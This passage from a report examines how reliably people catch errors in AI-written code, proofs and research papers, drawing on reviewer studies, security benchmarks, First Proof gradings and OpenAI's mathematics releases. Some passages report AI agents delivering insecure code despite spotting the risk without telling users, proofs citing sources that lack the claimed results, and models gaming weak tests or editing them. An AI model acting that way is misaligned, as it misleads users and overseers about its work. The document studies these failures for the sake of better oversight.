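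Both errors come from trusting user input and have similar remedies, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing check on the amount. The reviewers seem to have relied heavily on recognising a known pattern. Someone with no security training might have done better at finding the missing check by asking what would happen if a user requested minus five days' holiday.

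Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability and asked those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other error did. Eight of those who still missed it said they had mistaken another bug that the researchers had planted for the vulnerability. So finding one error can lead a reviewer to stop looking for others.

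In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review code for registering users on a website, and told them to assume that it compiled and passed all its tests. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote a user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Of the 33 reviewers who received no further instructions, one found the password logging and seven found the use of MD5.

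The other 117 reviewers were told to look for security problems. About 46% of them found the password in the log and 62% found the outdated method. Some of this group also had a checklist, but it made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the code.

Similar reviewers did much better when told what to look for, so lack of skill alone can't explain most of the uninstructed reviewers' misses. That is encouraging for ordinary teams, but instructions help less when reviewers lack the expertise, because telling them to look for security problems doesn't teach them that MD5 is unsafe. Among the uninstructed reviewers who missed the outdated method, lack of knowledge or experience was the most common explanation.

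### Judging code that AI wrote

An early experiment raised the worry that AI assistants make people overconfident. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) tested 47 people, mostly students, on five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, and 14 worked without one. On four of the five tasks, those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

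The study by Perry and colleagues had a small sample and used a model that is now outdated. The evidence was mixed even then. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues found only 10% more security bugs among people who used an assistant to write C code. The results of Perry and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how secure AI-written code is now. Their finding about confidence is more likely to last, because a user who can't recognise insecure code has little reason to doubt it, whichever model wrote it.

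Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied people who couldn't have written the code themselves. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals an AI system's analyses of sales data for an imaginary television company. The participants saw a plain-language description of each method and its results, but not the code. Every task included a note that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words. They earned $8 each, and the three who performed best earned another $6.

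Even so, at least one participant missed each flaw, and each of the ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored the season, although marketing staff know that seasons matter. When the system looked for ways to increase sales, it considered only levels of spending and other factors that the company had tried before, and nobody objected. The participants were better at spotting mistakes in the text than omissions. Some also raised false alarms. One thought the system should have used more of its data to test a model than to build it.

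In one task, the system had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and laid out the descriptions as separate steps. Eight of the nine who saw just the steps caught the error, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives for each step. With groups this small, chance could explain much of the difference, but the difference is consistent with the participants' complaint that the alternatives were too technical.

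The researchers made the task easier than it would be in an office by manually checking each description against its code and correcting any mismatches. A marketing manager using a chatbot has to trust the description, and can't see, for example, that the code divides by the wrong number.

Programmers don't always get a second opinion on AI-written code either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that AI agents had written for public software projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted changes had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. However, for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who had examined the code was the developer who requested it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues warn that whether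 agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on how one counts that developer.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Many insecure programs work, so reviewers who accept code because it works can miss security flaws. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) shows why correctness and security need separate checks. It gives an AI agent a software project and a change to make, then tests whether the agent's code behaves like a reference version. Code that behaves differently in any test counts as incorrect. The benchmark divides the correct code into three groups: code that contains a known vulnerability, code in which an automatic scanner finds some new risk, and code that passes both checks. A user who only tries out the new feature can't tell these groups apart.

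In another benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly had vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. Someone who accepted every working program on these tasks would have accepted mostly insecure ones. A benchmark built to test security probably includes more chances to make security mistakes than everyday programming does, and agents have improved since December 2025.

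An agent may identify a security risk and deliver insecure code anyway. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports this behaviour in 90 of the 434 runs it analysed for it. A user who looks only at the finished application would not learn of the risk.

When the researchers asked for production-ready code, failures to apply security rules that the request hadn't mentioned fell from 24.2% to 6.1%, but failures on requests that called for something insecure rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. Users with no security training are the least likely to notice that they have asked for something insecure.

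Ordinary calculations can also fail without warning. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested 450 scripts that three AI models wrote for requests from imaginary construction workers and safety managers. About 45% of the scripts that ran gave wrong results without any error message. The models were small or old, and the researchers used another AI model as a judge, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to current systems. But a safety manager who can't program would struggle to notice that any such script is wrong without the obvious sign of a crash.

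### Whether tests can replace reading

Many programmers would argue that nobody needs to read the code if the tests are good enough. Tests can check thousands of inputs in seconds, and they avoid the risk that a human reviewer gets tired or assumes somebody else has checked the security. Zietsman's experiments offer some support for this. Alongside the AI reviews, he ran scenarios, which are short examples of correct behaviour that a computer can check. One for the refund program might read, "Given a premium of 1,200 for a leap year, when the customer cancels with 90 days left, then the refund is 295.08."

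The scenarios caught all 15 bugs, including the medical one that every AI reviewer missed. Zietsman admits that they had an unfair advantage, because whoever wrote them knew exactly where each bug was. A team testing its own software would have to think of cases like the leap year without that knowledge.

The source of a test's expected answer therefore matters. Suppose the system that wrote the refund program also writes its tests. If it uses 365 days for every year, it will calculate the expected refund for 2028 as 295.89. The program will return the same figure and pass. It would pass any number of such tests because they contain the same mistake as the program, but it would fail a test based on the contract.

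The problem is milder when the program and the tests share only some blind spots, because the tests catch some of the errors. But errors from the shared blind spots still go unnoticed, as with the correlated research errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Passing the tests then makes the program look safer than it is.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. Zietsman cites *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), in which Ma and colleagues found that AI-written tests focused on the kinds of mistake AI models make and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers. This only partly supports the worry, because tests aimed at a model's typical mistakes might be quite useful when a model wrote the program. Zietsman also acknowledges that none of the cited studies measured how often a model fails to catch its own errors when it has nothing else to check the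 code against.

Training can make weak tests less reliable. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model when its programs passed two easy tests, and it went on to write incorrect programs that passed most of the evaluators' tests. A system that has to pass tests may also change them, so it is safer to keep some tests where the system can't read or edit them.

People could check the AI's tests instead of its code, but they don't seem to be very good at it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, statements in a program that specify what must be true at a given point. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident.

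These programmers flagged roughly 49% of the wrong assertions (*d* in the earlier formula) and 26% of the correct ones (*f*). If 20% of a system's assertions were wrong, their review would reduce the error rate among the accepted ones to about 15%. That is better than no review, but they would still accept just over half of the wrong assertions and reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

A refund scenario is easier to judge than most assertions because it contains no code. An insurance clerk who has never programmed can work out 1,200 × 90 ÷ 366 on a calculator and compare the answer with 295.08. Such scenarios let people use knowledge they already have, so the clerk may well review this part of the program better than a software engineer who has never seen the contract.

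The clerk still has to think of the right cases, and one who supplies examples only for ordinary years will approve the faulty program. Metamorphic tests, which compare a program's answers for related inputs, can find some errors without anyone supplying the right answer. If the clerk misreads the contract, the tests will check for the wrong answers. Correct refunds also don't show whether a stranger can open the customer database, so the insurer would have to ask someone else to check that.

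## Proofs that read well and fail

A mathematical proof is meant to show that a statement holds in every case, and it succeeds only if every step the conclusion depends on is sound. By contrast, an insurer can test a refund program one customer at a time, and a program with one bug may still pay most customers the right amount.

### One false step

Consider the claim that, for any whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 12, then n is a multiple of 12. Here is a proof:

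1. Suppose n² is a multiple of 12.
2. Since 12 = 3 × 4, n² is a multiple of 3 and also a multiple of 4.
3. Since n × n is a multiple of 3, n is a multiple of 3.
4. Since n × n is a multiple of 4, n is a multiple of 4.
5. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor apart from 1, any multiple of both is a multiple of 12. So n is a multiple of 12.

The claim is false. The square of 6 is 36, which is a multiple of 12, but 6 is not.

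The mistake is in step 4. Step 3 is sound because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product has to divide one of its factors. But 4 isn't prime, so it can divide 2 × 2 without dividing 2. The other steps are correct, and step 5 even covers a detail that many people would skip. Step 4 looks correct because it repeats step 3 with one number changed. A reviewer who tries 12, 24 and 36 will find nothing wrong.

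If n² is a multiple of 4, it follows only that n is even. With that correction, the argument proves a different theorem, that n is a multiple of 6.

A proof with a false step can still reach a true conclusion. For example, if n² is a multiple of 16, then n is a multiple of 4. Someone could "prove" this by noting that n² must be a multiple of 4 and wrongly inferring that n must be too. Testing the claim with examples won't expose the mistake, because the claim has no counterexamples, so the reviewer has to find the false step.

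Long proofs are especially fragile. If each step of a 100-step proof independently has a 99% chance of being sound, and the conclusion needs every step, the chance that the whole proof is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 100-sentence market report with the same accuracy would contain one mistake on average and could still be useful. Spot checks don't help much. If only one of the 100 steps is false, a reviewer who verifies 20 chosen at random has only a 20% chance of finding it.

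Errors also spread between results, because mathematicians often prove a smaller result, called a lemma, and use it in a larger proof. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, built a deliberately faulty example to show how their proof-checking platform handles this. In the example, a theorem's own argument passes the check, but the theorem inherits an error from a lemma, as does a further result that relies on it.

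### How people read proofs

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie Selden and John Selden studied how well students judge proofs. They gave eight undergraduates four short arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Other students had written the arguments, only one of which was a valid proof. One of the invalid arguments showed the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too.

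Slightly fewer than half of the students' first verdicts were right, about what coin flips would give. By the end of the interviews, after the students had reread and discussed the arguments, about 80% were right, so they knew enough to judge most of the arguments. At first, though, they tended to check the algebra line by line without asking whether the whole argument proved the theorem. The interviews may also have helped by hinting that something was wrong.

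Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians for *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012). The students spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the unstated reason why one line follows from another. That habit would help with the false proof above, because step 4 looks harmless until the reader asks why step 3 is true and whether the same reason applies to step 4.

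Expert mathematicians don't all apply the same standard to proofs. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. Roughly a quarter said it was, and the rest said it wasn't. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most still considered it valid.

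These mathematicians evidently thought the argument didn't need to fill the gap, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. This makes misses harder to count, because a proof that one expert wrongly accepts may be one that another expert considers complete.

### First Proof's second batch

Those studies used arguments that an undergraduate could follow. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round of First Proof, a project in which research mathematicians test whether AI systems can prove results that come up in current research.

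Working mathematicians contributed ten problems from fields ranging from computability theory to matroids. Each had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. Before the test, the contributors tried the problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none.

The four systems that took part were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, written by academic teams, that make many calls to publicly available models. First Proof ran all four itself, for up to 24 hours and without human help. A technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 submissions.

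Thirty specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. At least two read each proof, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict. "Minor revisions" meant that a mathematician who knew the field could fix any errors so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. That verdict and "essentially flawless" counted as passes.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected |
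|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. One passing solution, to a problem about a random version of the heat equation, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. But 22 of the 39 submissions failed, so a reviewer who accepted everything would have been wrong more often than right. Momus's team found signs that timeouts had corrupted its run, which may have worsened its results.

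Some of the failed submissions were much more likely than others to mislead a reviewer who couldn't check the proof. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 made real progress and stated clearly that it didn't prove the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 5 claimed a complete proof but contained a serious error. Both received the verdict "reject".

First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, uses scores from −1 to 1 that penalise wrong proofs. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, a proof with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, so a system should submit it only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Discouraging guesses matters most to people who can't check the mathematics, since they are the least able to tell a guess that looks like a proof from a real one.

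### Where the hard step should be

The referees found that submissions in the second batch tended to work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and then skip the hardest step. Some cited "standard arguments" for that step, and others cited papers that didn't contain it.

Problem 3 is a good example, because its easy part needs only school algebra. Several people own shares in a company, and each votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The task is to find the values of *p* for which, however the shares are divided, there is a probability of at least *p* that the yes voters hold at least a fraction *p* of the shares.

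Many values of *p* are easy to rule out. With two equal owners and a *p* between 1/2 and 1, both owners have to vote yes, and the chance of that is *p*², which is less than *p*. With three equal owners and a *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two have to vote yes, and the chance of that is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is again less than *p*. For *p* = 0.4, the chance is 0.352. That leaves 1/2, 1 and the range from 0 to 1/3.

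The hard part is proving the rule for the whole range of *p* up to 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, the mathematicians who set the problem, could prove it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking the question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and only partly solved. They suspect that covering the whole range may be about as hard as proving that conjecture in full.

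Submission 3B, from the UCLA system, correctly ruled out the easy values and dealt with 1/2 and 1. For the rest, it relied on two lemmas that it presented as consequences of published work. Neither lemma seems to appear in the sources it cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. All three referees recommended rejection. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submission, 3C, failed in much the same way. The referees noticed that a slightly weaker version of one of its lemmas would be another open conjecture.

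A reader who knows only school algebra could check the easy part of 3B and find it correct. If a human had written it, that would be a good sign, because people who are careful with simple steps are often careful with difficult ones. Here it was little evidence that the hard part was correct, and the citations made the gap look like settled mathematics.

Sometimes a reader who couldn't prove the result could still have caught the problem by opening the source. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submission on problem 4 "quoted" a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Proposition 9.1 is about something else, and the theorem doesn't appear anywhere in the paper.

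The quality of the writing was a poor guide to correctness. The referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 8 generally clear, but it replaced the crucial step with one vague paragraph citing important works that didn't support the claim. UCLA's answer to problem 7 was correct, but the referees agreed that it was too badly written to publish. It relied throughout on a term it never defined.

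An outsider might search for claims that a proof calls "standard" or "well-known" without justifying them. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, automated this search and used a second model to judge each hit. They applied this method to eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller Google model, for three problems from First Proof's first batch.

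All eight proofs failed, and each rested on an important claim that it didn't prove. In one, the model described the claim that the problem was designed to test as "a fundamental result", but the claim was false. The search found unproved claims in four of the proofs. The other four contained no telltale phrase, and some of them applied a real theorem to a situation that it didn't cover.

The study included no correct proofs, so it can't show how often the search would raise false alarms. The search would certainly raise some. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 9 in the second batch described results from recent papers as "standard", and the referees still passed it with minor revisions.

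### Experts from the next field

First Proof chose referees who knew each problem's field, so their verdicts don't show how well mathematicians outside that field would have judged the proofs. But their reports suggest which errors a mathematician from a neighbouring field could catch.

Some errors could be found with only general technique. On the first page of its answer to problem 4, Momus stated two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes. A referee imagined rescaling all the boxes by the same factor. If every side doubles, the left side of each inequality grows by a factor of 16 and the right side by a factor of 32, so the inequalities can't hold at every size. Any mathematician could have done this test, as could most physicists, who routinely check that the two sides of an equation have the same units.

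ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's error in problem 5 was much harder to see. The task was to decide whether a random process could have more than one long-run equilibrium. The submission used a published theorem as if its result held everywhere, which the proof required. The theorem guarantees the result only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

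Mathematicians in many fields know the difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere", but they might not know which of the two the cited theorem guarantees. They could find out by reading the source closely, though they would first have to suspect that citation among all the others.

Knowing that a result is missing from the literature is even harder. In its answer to problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a claim it called a known fact, but one of its citations proved only a special case and another was irrelevant. The referees knew that the general fact wasn't in the literature, but they thought it was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it. They debated whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions. A mathematician from another field would have had little reason to question the claim.

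An expert in a neighbouring field may therefore think they have checked a proof when they have only followed its routine parts, which were the strongest parts of these submissions. A complete outsider is less likely to make that mistake. The reports don't cover how often it happens. First Proof could find out by giving the same submissions to referees from neighbouring fields and comparing their verdicts with the specialists'.

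### Seven hundred Erdős problems

First Proof used problems whose answers somebody already knew. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unanswered questions, which a public website tracks. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues describe how a Google DeepMind system tried 700 that the site listed as open.

The system's own AI checker discarded most of the attempts and left a little over 200 candidates. Mathematicians then managed to grade 200 of these:

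| Result of expert grading | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Even the 13 weren't all new, because some of the problems already had solutions in the literature. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts four open problems that the system solved on its own.

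More than two thirds of the candidates that survived the AI screening were therefore wrong. Models have improved since then, so the share may be lower now. The 50 correct answers to unintended questions are a different kind of failure, because a reader could check every line of such a proof, find no errors, and still be mistaken about what it achieves. To notice the problem, they would have to know what Erdős meant, which may be obvious to a specialist even if the wording doesn't show it.

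Computer checking doesn't guarantee that a proof establishes the intended statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) warns that translating a statement into a formal language can change its meaning, even if the computer accepts both the translation and its proof.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They covered subjects from geometry to theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and picked the results it judged significant enough to publish. Some manuscripts claimed progress on famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers.

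In February, OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof's first batch and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In October it warned that results without a formalisation might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims and state assumptions more clearly.

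Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti reports that OpenAI discovered it in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

OpenAI made these changes to 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within days, before anyone could have read more than a small part of the collection, so 2.4% isn't an estimate of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

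Liu also reports that an AI checker he helped develop found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. The company's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, though the preprints' main conclusions still held. Liu has an interest in his own tool, and eleven preprints on central problems may not be typical of the rest.

Many experts struggled just to read the manuscripts. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He said that if it had reached him as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said much the same of some texts he saw. Hector Pasten, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was kinder about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other authors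 better.

Rejecting unreadable papers has probably served editors well with human authors, but some of the correct proofs in First Proof's second batch were very badly written. Editors who keep to this rule will reject some correct proofs, though dropping it would mean reading far more papers.

Specialists have to be selective even within their own fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been checked in Lean. He expects mathematicians to take some time to accept the results.

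By the end of November, OpenAI had formalised about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae. If the same share applies to the manuscripts, people still have to check about 420 of them. If each took the 100 hours that Mel Hochster spent on Carolyn Dean's flawed proof, one person working full-time would need 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years, to read them all once. Most are surely easier to check than Dean's proof, but few people can check each one.

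### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI gave the proof of its next large result to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. The result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward, asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the first part, in 1,147 pages.

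The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

This division of work is sensible because Lean can check the logical steps, and the physicists know the subject well enough to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. But their approval doesn't automatically extend to the 1,147 pages, because a text and its formalisation can differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports such a difference for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

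The main dispute has been about the statement's significance. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the author also establishes certain properties of the theory. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind, so it doesn't solve even the existence part of the problem.

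The blog is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its objection is serious, and Lean can't resolve it. People who know the problem well may also disagree about the proof's importance. Edward Witten, who co-wrote the problem's official description, called the proof a "very important milestone". *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, reports that Witten's co-author, Arthur Jaffe, was on the committee.

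The committee released the manuscript later in November after criticism of the secrecy. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, another post on the blog, says that the manuscript also covers two related theories and that the committee's assessments of those parts are highly incomplete.

Other authors now publish even less that a person can read. Liu reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, who found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. He released it as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note and no conventional paper. A mathematician judging whether the argument looks right can rely only on the note.

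## Scientific claims that look sound

A mathematician with enough time can check a proof from the page, because the whole argument is there. A paper about an experiment is a summary, so its readers don't see the patients, the raw measurements or, often, the analysis code. They learn about the researchers' choices only if the researchers mention them.

Suppose a company tests a sleeping pill that does nothing. Its researchers record 20 outcomes, such as hours slept and mood the next morning, and test each against the usual statistical threshold, which a useless pill passes by luck 5% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company then publishes a paper about the outcome that passed and leaves out the other 19.

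A second team might plan from the start to measure only that outcome, and get the same numbers. Its paper could match the company's word for word, yet it would be reasonable evidence that the pill works, while the company's paper is very weak evidence. Even an expert couldn't tell the two apart from the text, but would at least know to ask whether each team had registered its plan in advance.

Even a reviewer who sees everything a team did can't always establish that its claim is true. If the team does nothing wrong and tests a useless pill once, the pill will still pass one time in 20. Somebody has to repeat the study to find out whether luck explains the result.

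### What peer reviewers find

Journals ask scientists in the same field to review papers before publication. To test these reviewers, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers mentioned.

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, a report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

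In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test with 607 *BMJ* (medical journal) reviewers. They used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of academic publishing.

| Test paper | Major errors or weaknesses planted | Average number found | Share found |
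|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

These reviewers were qualified, and each error was in the manuscript. The figures therefore exclude problems like the 19 missing outcomes, which no reviewer could have found by reading it.

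Reviewers found some errors much more easily than others. In all three papers, the error they most often caught was biased randomisation, meaning that the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

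Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, together they would find about 64% of the errors. In practice they would probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to catch the same easy ones.

Finding one serious error can be enough for a reviewer to correctly reject a paper. If a paper contains nine independent errors and the reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. If the paper contains only one error, the chance is 29%. A system that makes fewer errors could therefore get a larger share of its flawed papers past the same reviewer, even if each error were no harder to find.

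Training helped only a little. In a trial, Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a face-to-face course and others a self-study package. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in peer review, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group soon afterwards, but the benefit had disappeared six months later.

Planted errors measure only misses. To measure false alarms too, researchers need to show people correct results as well.

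### Real and altered results

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) used a test called BrainBench in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts from recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, and neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. For example, a drug that increased activity in part of the brain in the original might reduce it in the altered version. The neuroscientists kept the background and methods the same, and the altered abstract still made sense.

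The test had 200 such pairs. The 171 participants were neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, who had to pick the real abstract from each pair they saw. This is close to a pure plausibility check, because neither version contained anything they could use to verify the result.

The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even among the 20% of answers where they rated their expertise on the abstract highest, only 66.2% were right. They were right more often when they felt more confident.

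Choosing between two versions is easier than judging one, because the reader can focus on where they differ. A standard model of such choices gives a rough estimate of how the neuroscientists would do with a single abstract. Someone who picks correctly from 63% of pairs would flag about 60% of altered abstracts and 40% of real ones, if they made both kinds of mistake at the same rate. If 20% of results were wrong, this reviewer would reduce the error rate among accepted results to about 14%, but would also reject about 40% of the correct results.

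Language models did much better than the experts, averaging 81.4%. Luo and colleagues calculated how probable each version was according to a model, based on the text it had been trained on, and counted the more probable version as its choice, rather than asking it for a verdict. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the result, so they had been using the background and methods too.

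The models and the experts had trouble with different abstracts. The correlation between a model's results and the experts' averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. A human expert might therefore be a more useful check on a model than a second model, which would often have trouble with the same abstracts.

People may also find it hard to follow how the models judge. In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models did well on BrainBench after training on scientific text written backwards. The researchers concluded that language models learn patterns in general, whether or not they resemble human language. A model trained this way can be good at judging which result is more likely without giving any reason that a scientist could examine.

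BrainBench has an important limit as a test of reviewing, because its right answer is the published result, which may be wrong. A reviewer who always prefers the expected result will tend to reject surprising discoveries, which are often the most worth knowing about. When an AI system invents a result, that result will probably fit the literature, so a good fit may be weak evidence that anybody did the experiment.

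### Two papers by AI agents

BrainBench showed only the abstract. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose reviewers who knew as much as possible about the question. They gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review what the agents wrote.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and rented processors for its experiments to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents surveyed the literature, fixed broken equipment and ran hundreds of experiments. On the conference's scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

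The lower-scoring paper was about models that predict from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and the agent had to design an alarm for this. It tried several signals from inside one such model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. It recommended a simpler alarm based on the model's stated confidence.

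Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap". Someone outside the field could have made this objection, because failing with a few methods doesn't prove that every method fails. But Nguyen also recognised that the recommended alarm was either an existing method or part of a different one, depending on which of the agent's two descriptions was right. An outsider would have thought the alarm was the paper's main contribution.

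The other paper examined whether developers could control a language model's personality by adjusting its internal weights. The agent also tested whether these adjustments led to harmful behaviour, and found that they didn't. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought this result was largely due to the agent's small training sets. He knew that the harmful behaviour is "finicky to elicit by default", so failing to produce it is weak evidence of safety. A reader without that experience might have found the result reassuring.

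Expertise also helped Africa recognize an interesting result. The agent had trained a model on the style of harmful answers without the harm, and the model picked up the style but did not behave badly. Africa considered this finding significant, although it sounds unremarkable, because earlier research had given specialists reason to expect the opposite.

The reviewers' complaints therefore required very different amounts of knowledge:

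| Problem in the agents' papers | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|
| A few failures presented as proof that nothing works | Ordinary logic |
| The main text and an appendix describe different tests | Patience |
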